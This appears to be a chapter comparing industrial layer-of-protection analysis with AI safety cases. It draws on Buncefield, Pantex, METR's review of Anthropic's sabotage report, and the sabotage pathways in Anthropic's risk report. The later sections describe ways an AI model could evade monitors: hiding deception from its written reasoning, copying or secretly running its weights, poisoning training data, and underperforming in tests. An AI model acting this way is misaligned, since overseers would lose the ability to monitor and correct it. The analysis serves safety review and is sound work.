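Listing the sprinklers at Los Alamos as a safeguard doesn't show how often they would fail to open. Chemical plants and fuel depots use a method called layer of protection analysis to estimate how often each safeguard would fail when needed. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, traces the method to the 1990s, when Dow and other companies developed it with the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a US engineering body.

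The method gives credit to independent protection layers. A safeguard is one of these if it works whether or not the initiating event or any other credited safeguard has failed. The analyst takes one cause of an accident and multiplies:

Accident frequency = frequency of the cause × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × …

A layer's failure probability is the chance that it doesn't work when needed. Analysts can also multiply by the chance that other necessary conditions hold, such as a spark igniting the vapour or a person standing nearby.

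Suppose the level gauge on a petrol tank sticks once in ten years, so the tank keeps filling while the screen shows plenty of room. An alarm should prompt an operator to close the valve, but this fails one time in ten. A trip switch should also close the valve automatically, but it fails one time in a hundred. The tank then overflows 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

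An engineer then traces the wiring and finds that the alarm takes its reading from the gauge. If the gauge sticks, the alarm will not sound, so the alarm's failure probability in this scenario is 1, not 0.1. The estimate becomes 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or once in 1,000 years. The owner had been overstating the risk reduction from the safeguards by a factor of ten, although the tank's actual risk has not changed.

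The alarm still deserves credit against other causes. In Chambers's example, workers open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 fills, or 0.25 times a year at 50 fills a year. The alarm can help if the gauge on that tank works and a different person answers the alarm.

| Cause | Times a year | Alarm and operator fail | Trip switch fails | Overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
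| Workers fill the wrong tank | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00025 |
| Both causes | | | | 0.00125 |

Together, the two causes give one overflow in 800 years. Chambers warns that some analysts look only at the worst cause, which here would give one in 1,000 years. The error is small here, but with five equally likely causes the true frequency would be five times the reported one.

### Three tests for a layer

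*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) requires every layer of protection to be effective, independent and auditable. This British guidance for fuel depots comes from the Process Safety Leadership Group, a body of specialists from industry and the regulator.

An effective layer can detect the danger, work out what to do, and do it in time, without help from another layer. An alarm by itself only detects the danger, so the layer has to include the person who hears it and the valve that person closes, and the failure probability has to cover all three.

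The gas room's fault schedule breaks this rule. It gives the frequency of harm to the technicians as once in 5,000 years, based on a leak every 50 years and an alarm that fails one time in a hundred. This omits the chance that the technicians hear the alarm but don't leave in time. If they hesitate too long in one leak out of ten, the whole layer of alarm and evacuation fails about 11% of the time, and the estimate becomes roughly once in 460 years. Improving the alarm would barely change that figure, so the owner would do better to hold more drills.

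The tank alarm failed the test of independence. In the simplest form of the method, two layers that share a sensor, a valve or an operator count as one. Analysts may instead claim "sufficient" independence if they study in detail how each part could fail. Even then, if a failure of the tank's ordinary control system starts the accident, they can credit another function of that system with at most a tenfold reduction in risk.

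Independence is harder to achieve between people than between sensors. A supervisor may confirm that a valve is closed, but if the operator pointed out which valve to look at, both can be wrong about the same valve. An operator who expects a check may also take less care. Under the guidance, a check therefore earns no credit unless someone can give a good explanation of what the checker could see that the first person couldn't.

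A layer is auditable only if its owner knows how its performance could decline, what to check and how often, and how to confirm that the checks happen. Informal habits don't qualify, because they can change without anyone knowing. A worker who glances at the tank on the way to lunch may well prevent an overflow one day, but could take a different route next month. A written procedure isn't a layer either, because it can't detect a rising level or close a valve. Credit can be given only for the performance of the people who follow it.

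### When layers fail together

Two layers that share no parts can still fail for the same reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. For example, two switches of the same model may have the same manufacturing flaw, or one technician may set both incorrectly.

The simplest way to estimate it is the beta-factor model. Beta is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause affecting the other layers too. For two layers with the same failure probability Q, the chance that both fail is approximately:

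Joint failure = beta × Q + ((1 − beta) × Q)²

Suppose two layers each fail one time in a hundred, and a tenth of those failures come from shared causes. The probability that both fail is then 0.001 from shared causes plus 0.009² from separate failures that happen to coincide, or about 0.0011. Simply multiplying the two failure rates would give 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of about eleven.

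More than nine-tenths of that joint probability comes from the shared causes, so adding a third layer of the same kind lowers it only from 0.0011 to 0.0010. Multiplying the three layers' failure probabilities would give one in a million. Choosing a different kind of second layer that reduces beta to 0.01 would lower the joint probability to about 0.0002. An owner who can fund only one improvement should usually make the layers less alike.

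The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers the beta-factor model useful when data are scarce or a simple estimate is enough. The model's weakness is that it assumes every shared failure disables the whole group of components. The commission uses a more detailed method for its own power plant models, which estimates the probabilities from records of past failures.

Those records have gaps too. Even with decades of them, the industry can't always usefully estimate how likely two different machines are to fail because of something they share. In 1998, the packing failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps at the Sequoyah plant, because the two types had similar parts despite their different drives. The commission recommends against modelling this kind of overlap explicitly, since there are so few cases that the estimate would be very uncertain. It tells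 analysts to treat the overlap as an uncertainty in the results instead.

### The fuel depot reviews after Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, staff at the Buncefield fuel depot in England were filling Tank 912. A gauge was supposed to show the fuel level, and an independent switch was supposed to stop the flow if the tank became too full. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011), the gauge had stuck, as it had done repeatedly since the tank was serviced that August, and the switch didn't work. The switch needed a padlock to hold a lever in its working position, and the supplier had not communicated this. About 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed before the vapour exploded.

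The tank nominally had two safeguards against overflow, a gauge and a switch. The gauge stuck repeatedly within four months, which made it far less reliable than one that sticks once in ten years. The switch was inoperable and deserved no credit. Anyone auditing it would have needed to know about the padlock.

Depot operators then used layer of protection analysis to work out how reliable their overfill protection had to be, and sent their studies to Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, reviewed 15 of these studies for HSE, seven of them in detail. The most common problem was that analysts had copied failure figures from tables in a standard without showing that the figures suited the site. Many had not shown that their layers were independent, and often the same level sensor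 or controller seemed to serve more than one layer. None of the studies explained how the possible causes of an overflow had been identified. Only one tested how much the result would change if an assumption was wrong, and it did so for only one variable.

These examples come from the detailed reviews, in which the companies are anonymous:

| Company | What the analysts counted | Effect on the calculation |
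|---|---|---|
| A | Several people's checks, multiplied together as if each were independent | A fatal overflow of ethanol about once in 4.7 million years, before counting either protection layer |
| B | Two petrol detectors, one for liquid and one for vapour, that the company had not yet installed | A 1.9% chance of missing an overflow, when the reviewers would accept no less than 75% |
| G | Staff training, the site fire alarm and emergency procedures | A tenfold reduction in risk that the reviewers wanted removed |

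Some analysts also counted the depot's low staffing twice. They used it to argue that probably nobody would be near the explosion, and again to argue that an explosion probably wouldn't kill anyone. The second probability should be the chance of death for someone who is already there.

The reviewers worked only from the documents, so they may have misjudged some sites. They also noted that most of the studies led to sensible advice. Eleven of the 15 recommended adding or upgrading to a safety system with a formal reliability rating, usually one that would close the valve automatically. The errors matter more where analysts concluded that the existing protection was good enough, as Company A's analysts did.

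The Process Safety Leadership Group used the review for its December 2009 guidance, which lists common failings. The regulator then requested new studies from the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls in the Application* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) reports that analysts were supplying more evidence than before, but that some still credited a gauge's alarm in accidents that began with the gauge failing.

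In one of the new studies, a second operator measured the tank by hand to check the first operator's reading. The analysts gave each operator an error rate of one in a thousand and multiplied the two to get one in a million. HSE's specialists regard one in a thousand as very low for a single operator, and two colleagues on the same site are likely to influence each other. An engineer at one company didn't know where its error rates came from, only that the company had always used them.

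Chambers and Pearson don't say how many studies contained each error, so it is hard to tell how much the guidance helped, though it clearly didn't remove the need for an outsider to check the sums. A line reading "two independent checks, one in a million" looks precise, and a reader who doesn't know that the two operators work side by side has no reason to doubt it.

### Whether the numbers carry over to AI

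AI developers also use safeguards in layers. A developer may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a second model to filter its inputs and outputs, and have staff review suspicious accounts. If each layer misses one harmful request in a hundred, the three together miss one in a million if their misses are independent, and more if requests that get past one layer are also likely to get past the others.

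A monitor that flags a dangerous request on Friday evening is not a complete safeguard if nobody reads the flag until Monday. To test whether the safeguard is effective, the developer can measure how long staff take to respond and compare that with how quickly the harm could happen.

Auditability also applies to AI safeguards. A developer can send known harmful requests through the live system and see whether the filter and the staff catch them. These audits have to be more frequent than audits of a valve, which stays the same until someone replaces it. An update to the model or the filter may make last month's result out of date.

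The failure probability is much harder to transfer from a petrol tank's alarm to a filter, because attackers look for whatever the filter misses. Security researchers have repeatedly found that defences which stop nearly every attack in a fixed test do much worse against people who study the defence and adapt. A one-in-a-hundred failure rate describes the attacks that the testers tried. Once somebody finds a method that works, the filter's probability of failing against it may be close to 1, and other people can copy the method.

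Even an attacker who learns nothing from failed attempts is more likely to succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. How often people will attempt misuse is also uncertain, because it depends on how many want to misuse the model, and news of a successful attack may encourage more people to try.

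It is useful to ask whether AI safeguards are independent, but independence is difficult to demonstrate. If the developer builds the filter from the same underlying model as the system it protects, or trains both on the same examples, both may fail on the same disguised request. Buying the filter from another company may not be enough, since researchers have found that attacks developed against one model often work on others. An attacker can also search for a request that gets past both layers, and a beta factor based on past failures can't account for this deliberate effort to make them fail together.

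Developers can measure how often safeguards fail together instead of assuming a rate. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, and the filter and the account monitor each miss ten. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same attempt about once in 10,000. If five of the 1,000 get past both, the actual rate is one in 200, or fifty times higher. Testers have to run every attempt through both layers, including those the first one blocks. The result covers only the attacks they thought of, but it would expose a bad assumption about independence.

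If an AI agent sometimes deletes the wrong file by mistake during routine work, nobody is steering it towards the gaps in its safeguards. The developer could therefore use records of enough similar tasks to estimate how often the agent makes this mistake and how often a confirmation step catches it. The developer would need to redo the estimate for a new model or a new kind of work.

A safety case should not treat every failure by the model as an ordinary mistake. If a safeguard is meant to stop a model from evading its overseers, the model is the adversary, and its behaviour in tests may not be representative. Developers have reported that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

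For safeguards against an adversary, a developer would do better to report how much effort the safeguard withstood than a single failure probability. For a filter, it could state how many specialists attacked it, for how long, what they knew about it, and what they achieved. These details can't be multiplied together like failure probabilities, but they show readers why the developer is confident in the safeguard and when that confidence might no longer be justified, for example when attackers get better tools.

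The depot guidance also suggests a cautious default of counting two AI safeguards as one layer until joint tests support more. The developer can still list the second safeguard as uncredited, keep it running, and claim credit for it once testers have attacked both together. Developers could object that this default gives them little reason to build the second safeguard, even though two safeguards are usually harder for an attacker to get past. That objection would be fair if the second safeguard were ignored altogether.

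## How reviewers look for safeguards the document leaves out

A reviewer can check the failure rate of every safeguard listed in a safety case and still miss one that it leaves out. In the workshop, nobody would ask how often the concrete wall fails, because the wall isn't in the calculation. Reviewers can look for such omissions in several ways, some of which need only the document, while others need access to the site and its staff.

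### Removing safeguards on paper

The easiest method is the test that determined the status of each feature of the gas room. The reviewer imagines removing a feature and checks whether the conclusion still holds. This works for anything the reviewer can think of, including a wall that appears only on a floor plan, but it can't reveal a feature the reviewer doesn't think of.

A more systematic method is to remove all the safeguards at once and see which ones the analysts still assume. The Department of Energy gives reviewers of safety analyses at its nuclear sites a set of questions, including whether the analysts did an unmitigated analysis of each accident and whether they assumed anything in it that the rules forbid. If a calculation that should leave out filters includes one, the analysts were relying on it.

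These questions work well for finding a safeguard that changed a number in the analysis, but less well for finding one that kept a whole accident out of it. The workshop owner never calculated what a leak into the office would do, so a reviewer has no figure to question.

Assumptions can also become harder to spot as a document goes on. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British inspectors that the regulator has since replaced, lists common faults. In one, authors assume early on that two safety systems are far enough apart for fire safety, and later sections present this as fact without support. The distance between the systems is a safeguard, and a builder could reduce it. An inspector who imagined the systems side by side would see the problem, but nothing in the later sections shows that the separation was only assumed.

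### Tracing in both directions

Reviewers can also take each fault in turn and look for the safeguard against it. If they find none, either nothing protects people from that fault or the document leaves the safeguard out. They can then work backwards from each safeguard to the fault it deals with. Suppose the workshop's maintenance plan includes a yearly check of the door seal, but no row of the fault schedule mentions the seal. Somebody had a reason for that check, perhaps to keep gas out of the corridor, so the schedule may be missing a fault.

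The Department of Energy expects its reviewers to trace both ways. They also have to check for the equipment that each safeguard needs and the equipment that staff need to carry out a credited rule. If a neighbouring building provides some of the protection, the safety analysis should identify that too.

Reviewers check for external services because authors often stop at the edge of their own system. A 2022 list of problems from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, includes safety cases that leave out the service supplies a plant depends on. ONR's 2026 guide still warns of claims on external services that authors have not fully identified. For example, the register may list a cooling pump but not the power line that runs it, which belongs to another company whose engineers may not know the register exists.

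Tracing, like the fault schedule itself, can't help with a fault nobody has thought of. Reviewers may also accept a safeguard because its name seems to fit the fault. For example, an entry for "ventilation" opposite "gas leak" looks complete even if the fan is in the wrong room.

### Visiting the site and reading its procedures

On a site visit, a reviewer can see what the authors got wrong or what has changed since they wrote. ONR lists several reasons why a safety case may not match the plant, including ageing, poorly controlled modifications and authors who don't know the facility. It also warns about the combined effect of many modifications that may each have looked harmless. A reviewer visiting the workshop would probably notice a new cable hole in the wall.

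Reviewers visiting a site may notice a hole in a wall without realising that it matters, because a wall that acts as a safeguard looks like any other wall. They have to keep asking what would happen if an ordinary object weren't there. They also see the site on only one day, when staff may have tidied up.

For its reviews, the Department of Energy suggests walking through the facility to see "new or significantly modified safety controls". This is a sensible way to confirm that listed equipment exists, but a reviewer who visited only those items would miss older safeguards that the document leaves out, such as a wall.

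Operating procedures are useful to reviewers because the people who write them often add precautions that the safety analysts never knew about. If the workshop's instructions tell technicians to shut the door before they open the valve, the reviewer should ask whether the safety case depends on a closed door. Comparing the procedures with the safety case can also reveal conflicts. For example, the safety case allows technicians one minute to leave, but the emergency procedure might tell them to close the valve first.

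This method misses unwritten habits and relies on staff following the written procedure. It can also produce a long list of candidates, most of them irrelevant to a serious accident. The reviewer then has to go back to the first method and imagine removing each one.

### Raising doubts and questioning people separately

A reviewer can also raise defeaters, or specific doubts, against each claim in the document. This is probably the best of the document-only methods for finding places where one part of a system depends on another, and it found some in the Large Hadron Collider. But reviewers need to know enough to think of the right doubts, and even in the Collider review, the outside team missed or dismissed some that CERN's own experts raised.

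Interviews can supply some of that knowledge. The reviewer might ask the owner, a technician and the electrician what keeps gas out of the office. If the technician says "we always tape over the gap", the tape is a safeguard that the safety case left out. Asking them separately is better, because in a meeting the others may agree with the owner. Even separate interviews won't reveal a mistake that everyone shares.

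Interviewing the wrong people can undermine this method. The Department of Energy suggests interviewing its own reviewers and the contractor's safety managers, analysts and system engineers. Its list leaves out operators and maintenance crews, though they are the people most likely to know about the tape. ONR cites a lack of operator input as one reason safety cases fail to match the plant.

### Missing safeguards at the Pantex weapons plant

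Technicians at the Pantex Plant in Texas assemble and dismantle nuclear weapons. In *Recommendation 2019-01* (2019), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board told the Energy Secretary that the plant lacked adequate safeguards against some serious accidents. Such an accident could make a weapon's conventional explosives react violently or cause a nuclear detonation. Either could expose the public to far more than 25 rem, the dose at which the Energy Department requires its strongest class of safeguard.

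The accidents would begin with ordinary mishaps, such as someone dropping a component, knocking or gouging a weapon, or tripping and falling onto it. The Board found that some scenarios had no adequate safeguard. In others, a safeguard may have existed, but no document linked it to the hazard. In still others, the plant had named a safeguard that was not robust enough to rely on. The Board's staff did find adequate safeguards for the "vast majority" of credible scenarios.

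In November 2017 the staff reviewed the hazard analysis for the W88 warhead to see whether the plant had corrected a problem that the Board had reported in July 2010. They searched its hazard tables and the related accident analyses for the safeguard that was supposed to prevent each catastrophic outcome. The gaps they found led them to examine four more weapon types, the B61, W76, W78 and W87. Over the next few months they questioned the contractor and the department's local office about specific scenarios. They called their review thorough but not exhaustive, and warned that there might be more gaps.

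The 2010 problem was a calculation that let analysts leave out safeguards. The laboratories that design the weapons estimate how likely a particular knock is to cause a catastrophe. If the probability is above one in a billion, the plant must treat the accident as possible. But the contractor had been multiplying this probability by the frequency of the knock. Suppose a technician falls against a weapon once in 50 years and each fall has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a detonation. The product is one detonation in 500 million years, so an analyst could dismiss the scenario as too unlikely to need safeguards.

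The department's current standard does not allow analysts to dismiss these accidents on the grounds that the initial event is rare, except for natural events such as earthquakes. The rule is sensible even if the arithmetic is right, because the number of falls depends on clear floors and on where people walk. An analyst who dismissed the scenario would not list either as a safeguard.

The plant had known about the problem for more than seven years when the staff began their review. The contractor's first improvement plan, from 2011, was due to finish by the end of the 2015 financial year, but a new plan replaced it in 2013. The 2015 and 2016 editions of the new plan listed this work as "Ongoing", and the 2017 edition gave no status.

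The Board's investigation also found a weakness in the plant's procedure for handling discrepancies. If staff discovered that conditions didn't match the safety documents, they had three days to correct the mismatch without stopping work or telling the department. Someone could therefore find a missing safeguard during a site visit without anyone having to ask what else depended on it.

The department had begun to act before the Board issued its recommendation. In September 2018 it approved new binding rules to prevent falls, under which technicians approach a weapon along suitable paths and staff remove tripping hazards at the start of a shift. The rules were in place by the end of February 2019 in all the active rooms where people work on nuclear explosives. The Board also wanted the plant to use equipment and process design to eliminate the hazard or shield the weapons.

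The Department of Energy accepted the recommendation in April 2019. According to its *Implementation Plan for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2019-1* (2020), it had by then approved revised hazard analyses for the B61 and W88. The contractor then reviewed the other weapon types, transport and site-wide operations. Where the reviews found a credible accident without a credited safeguard, a formal process imposed restrictions or temporary protection until engineers resolved the problem. The plan was a second version. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Tweaking Plan to Implement Safety Board Recommendations for Pantex* (2019) reported that a senior official had conceded the first needed revision.

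The two sides still disagreed about how serious the gaps were. The department maintained that its existing analyses and safeguards protected people adequately, and described the new work as a further reduction in risk. It gave the root cause as "Differing Interpretation of Existing Requirements". That could explain the contractor's original omissions, but it is a weaker explanation for the years after 2010, because by then the Board had told the department which interpretation it thought was wrong.

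### METR's questions about a sabotage report

An outside reviewer of an AI model has no physical site to inspect, and the developer holds most of the relevant records. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how a reviewer can still search for omissions. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the report, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR received a draft on 20 August 2025.

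Early in the review, METR wrote an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected to be load-bearing, meaning that its own assessment would depend on them. It asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. These were among the assumptions:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities METR cared about, which would make tests of those abilities misleading.
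- The model did not do enough hidden computation between visible pieces of text to reason about something as complex as deceiving its testers.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly in tests, even in earlier versions from the same training.
- Anthropic had not withheld any other information that researchers would consider essential.

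This questionnaire applies the method of imagining a safeguard removed. METR worked out what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold, so it did not depend on the authors to identify their own assumptions. Such a checklist is still limited by what the reviewer can anticipate. The last item is meant to catch the rest, but it works only if the developer recognises which facts matter.

After reading the answers and the unredacted report, METR asked for more detail on five subjects.

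| What METR asked about | What came of it |
|---|---|
| How Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, which look for bad behaviour | Anthropic shared evidence; METR considered a test of its own but decided that its examples were a poor match |
| A "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and what Anthropic did about it | Anthropic shared evidence |
| How much more effective computing power went into the new model than into earlier ones | Anthropic explained its estimates, which METR could not directly verify |
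| Whether training could have made the model's written reasoning less reliable | Anthropic corrected its earlier answer |
| Whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it | Anthropic said it had received no reports of its safety policy being broken in relation to sabotage |

The correction concerned the text in which Claude works through a problem before answering. Anthropic's argument relied partly on people and software being able to see signs of bad intentions in that text. But if training penalises a model for writing about deception, the model may learn to leave it out of the text and still deceive, and monitoring the text would then miss the deception.

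Anthropic indicated in its checklist answers that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in its documentation for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

METR could not have found this by reading the draft more carefully, because the authors apparently believed their first answer. The request for details made someone at Anthropic go back and check. This is a good reason for reviewers to ask for the evidence behind a confirmation, especially when an important safeguard depends on it.

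An earlier version of METR's review contained 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version had 3 and 9. METR calls a disagreement "significant" if it adds real uncertainty to a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion. The fall is encouraging, but it doesn't equal the number of issues fixed, because some issues in the published version were new and Anthropic had also dealt with points that METR raised in conversation.

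One of the three remaining significant issues involves something close to an unlisted safeguard. Anthropic's argument depended on how complicated it would be for the model to sabotage safety research or poison the training data of future models. METR objected that Anthropic had not explained in the report how it judged this, and that the difficulty probably depends on the company's own precautions. Without any precautions, current models could conceivably carry out such sabotage. Anthropic had therefore relied on some safeguards when it called the task complicated, without naming them at that point.

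METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal chat system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed one person and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very little evidence about a company where different teams train, monitor and test the models. METR's request that employees be able to read the company's answers was potentially a stronger check, because anyone who noticed an error could report it.

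METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Outsiders can't check much of the work behind that judgement, since the checklist answers remain confidential. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement but made no changes.

### How reliably people find the flaws

Pantex and the Anthropic review show that outsiders can find omissions, but nobody knows how many those outsiders missed. Researchers would need documents with a known number of flaws to measure that.

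*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) combines a survey of faulty reasoning in real safety arguments with a wider survey of fallacies, to help engineers who have no training in logic. One of its categories is the omission of key evidence. The study is good evidence that real safety arguments contain mistakes a careful reader can find. It gives no detection rate for reviewers, because nobody knew how many mistakes those arguments contained.

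Software engineers have run experiments that come closer. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili put 48 graduate students into 16 teams of three. Each team inspected two descriptions of what a piece of software should do. Some students read without a set method and some used a general checklist. Others followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, and each member of the team looked for a different class.

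The students with specific procedures found more faults, because they did better on the faults they were looking for and no worse on the rest. The general checklist was no better than reading without a method. Team meetings made no overall difference, because the new faults found in meetings were offset by faults that someone had found alone and then failed to report.

The participants were students and the documents were not safety cases, so the results may not transfer directly. They still suggest that a review team should give its members different jobs, with one person tracing faults to safeguards and another comparing the operating procedures with the document. They also suggest collecting each person's notes before the team meets. A general list of common faults, such as the British regulator's, may help less than readers expect unless someone turns it into specific tasks.

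No published experiment appears to have tested whether a list of credited safeguards helps reviewers find the missing ones. The checklist in the 1995 study was a set of prompts for the reader, not a list of safeguards. A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a sound safety case, delete every mention of a few essential safeguards, and give all the reviewers the same argument but only half of them a list of the remaining safeguards. They would then count how many of the deleted safeguards each group noticed were missing. The group with the list might well do worse if its members checked every entry and looked no further.

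## How AI developers' safety documents name their safeguards

Researchers worked out how to argue that an advanced AI system is safe before any developer had published a complete argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds by what each relies on.

| Kind of argument | Why the system is supposed to be safe | What has to stay true |
|---|---|---|
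| Inability | It couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Testers haven't underestimated it, and nobody makes it more capable |
| Control | Restrictions around it prevent a catastrophe | The restrictions hold against a model or user trying to get past them |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | It behaves in use as it did in tests |
| Deference | AI advisers judge it to be safe | The advisers are honest and at least as reliable as human experts |

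Only the control argument relies on safeguards around the model, such as a monitor that blocks dangerous actions. In an inability argument, the model's limits keep the worst accident small, as the one-cylinder rule does in the gas room. These limits are therefore an initial condition, and the argument may fail for a more capable model. In a trustworthiness argument, the main safeguard is the model's training. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use arguments further down the table as their models improve.

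They also tell developers to justify their assumptions about the setting, such as the assumption that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which anyone would need to run a copy). In Goal Structuring Notation, an author could record this as an assumption without ever supporting it.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute later developed some of these categories, with a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks and a sketch of a control argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this line of work uses the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In one template, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is supported directly by evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

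Their main complaint is that the work concentrates on the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. An AI developer who follows the templates mostly argues that it tested the model and found nothing wrong. Such a document can easily omit safeguards from early in development, such as removing information about weapons from the training data. Clymer and colleagues deliberately covered only deployment and said that others could adapt their framework to training, but the gap still matters to anyone looking for a full list of safeguards.

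Feakins and colleagues present a worked safety case as a tree, with the top-level claim that an AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. One branch covers a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and the other covers help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each branch includes safeguards from development, deployment and after deployment, with evidence under each.

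For weapons, developers also assess what risk remains after each safeguard. Some dangerous material stays in the training data because the data is too large to clean completely. Training on people's ratings of the model's answers teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but imperfectly, so the developer adds training in which the model reasons about written safety rules before it answers. Someone in charge must then accept the remaining risk, including the chance that training on these ratings has made the model flatter its users.

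Arranging safeguards by stage makes the early ones hard to forget. But the case is only an illustration, with evidence taken from published research. It doesn't show whether the top claim would still hold if any one safeguard failed. The two kinds of training also act on the same model, so a request that gets past one might well get past the other.

### What Anthropic's reports say is load-bearing

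In October 2025 Anthropic published the report that METR had examined with its checklist of assumptions, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that they had reached a level of risk fixed in advance.

The pilot report has three general claims and nine "pathways" by which sabotage could lead to a later catastrophe. For each pathway, Anthropic (2025) rated the factors that make it less likely. The company considered its evidence strongest against pathways that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without anyone noticing.

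Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers all of the company's models and adds risks from weapons and from automated research. Its section on sabotage deals mainly with Claude Opus 4.6 and has eight pathways and four general claims:

1. Anthropic's current training is unlikely to give a model dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
2. Tests and monitoring found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
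3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. Opus 4.6 is too limited in unwritten reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm easily while Anthropic's monitoring and security are in place.

In one passage, Anthropic states directly what its conclusion depends on. It says that its expectations from training, its findings about the model's goals, its safeguards and its findings about the model's abilities "are all load-bearing for most risk pathways", and that a substantial change in any one of them could raise the risk substantially. This is the same test used to classify each feature of the gas room.

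However, "safeguards" in that passage covers several measures. Employees report odd behaviour, software monitors some of the models' work, and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) restrict some coding agents. Security controls protect the weights, and people and a Claude model review new code. Anthropic doesn't think any one of these gives very strong assurance alone, but has reasonable confidence in the combination. A reader can tell that the combination is necessary, but not whether it would still be enough without code review.

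Anthropic says that the model's limits are central to many of its arguments, but that "we do not always list this directly". It lists them only where they directly stop the model from following a pathway. More often, they help indirectly by making the company confident that a simple monitor would catch bad behaviour.

Anthropic's monitors may work only while the model isn't capable enough to evade them, just as the alarm with its sensor in the extraction duct worked only while the fan was running. Someone who read only the rating for monitoring wouldn't know that a more capable model could make the same monitor much less useful.

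### Ratings are not the same as credit

The ratings for five of the eight pathways look like this:

| Pathway | Model has no inclination to do it | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other factors rated moderate or strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor work on safety research | Strong | Weak | None |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate | None |
| Copying weights to an outside server and operating there | Moderate | Moderate | High odds of detection; limited stakes |
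| Running a hidden copy on Anthropic's own computers | Moderate | Weak | None |
| Distorting decisions in a major government | Strong | Weak | Limited access |

A rating shows how much a factor helps, but not whether the conclusion needs it, which is what makes a safeguard credited. For government decisions, Anthropic says that the model's lack of inclination is largely enough to rule out the risk, so the monitoring there is close to uncredited. For a hidden copy on Anthropic's own computers, the company rates nothing as strong and monitoring as weak, yet it judges the overall risk of sabotage very low. A manager who wanted to cut back the monitoring couldn't tell from the ratings whether that conclusion needs all of the factors together or whether lack of inclination is enough.

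The summary can also point to the wrong safeguard. For the poisoning of training data, it gives a moderate rating to "monitoring and related safeguards", but the full discussion gives that rating to Anthropic's review of the data itself, in which automatic filters check much of the data and staff look at samples. A reader might reasonably take "monitoring" to mean watching the models at work, and never ask about the filters. Anthropic has also redacted part of the text about the filters. Its technical employees and some outside reviewers could read the redacted parts of its separate report on Opus 4.6, which has nearly the same text on sabotage.

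"High odds of detection" is also a puzzling entry, because monitoring would detect a model copying weights, and monitoring already has its own column. Anthropic may have had another means of detection in mind, but the summary seems to count the same safeguard twice, as some of the fuel depot analysts did.

Anthropic comes closest to a register, with a table of thirteen "load-bearing" claims and an example of what would undermine each. One claim is that many forms of monitoring let people see what the model is doing. That claim would be in doubt if Anthropic deployed a new model where a pathway clearly applied and fewer than 25 technical staff could see the model's behaviour. Another is that people still take part in all critical safety and security research. These entries are useful because an employee could check them.

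The table's entries lack much of what Jefferson Lab records for a nitrogen orifice. None has a named owner, a date for the next test or an agreed substitute for when the safeguard is out of action. The table also mixes safeguards with initial conditions, such as the claim that no major government relies heavily on Claude for important decisions.

The table's heading limits it to claims that "could plausibly be invalidated". That suits its purpose of helping people decide whether the report still applies to a later model. But the workshop owner would have left the concrete wall out of such a table, because he never expected anyone to cut through it. The table also omits the filters on training data, although Anthropic rates data review as a moderate protection against poisoning.

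### METR's reviews of the 2026 reports

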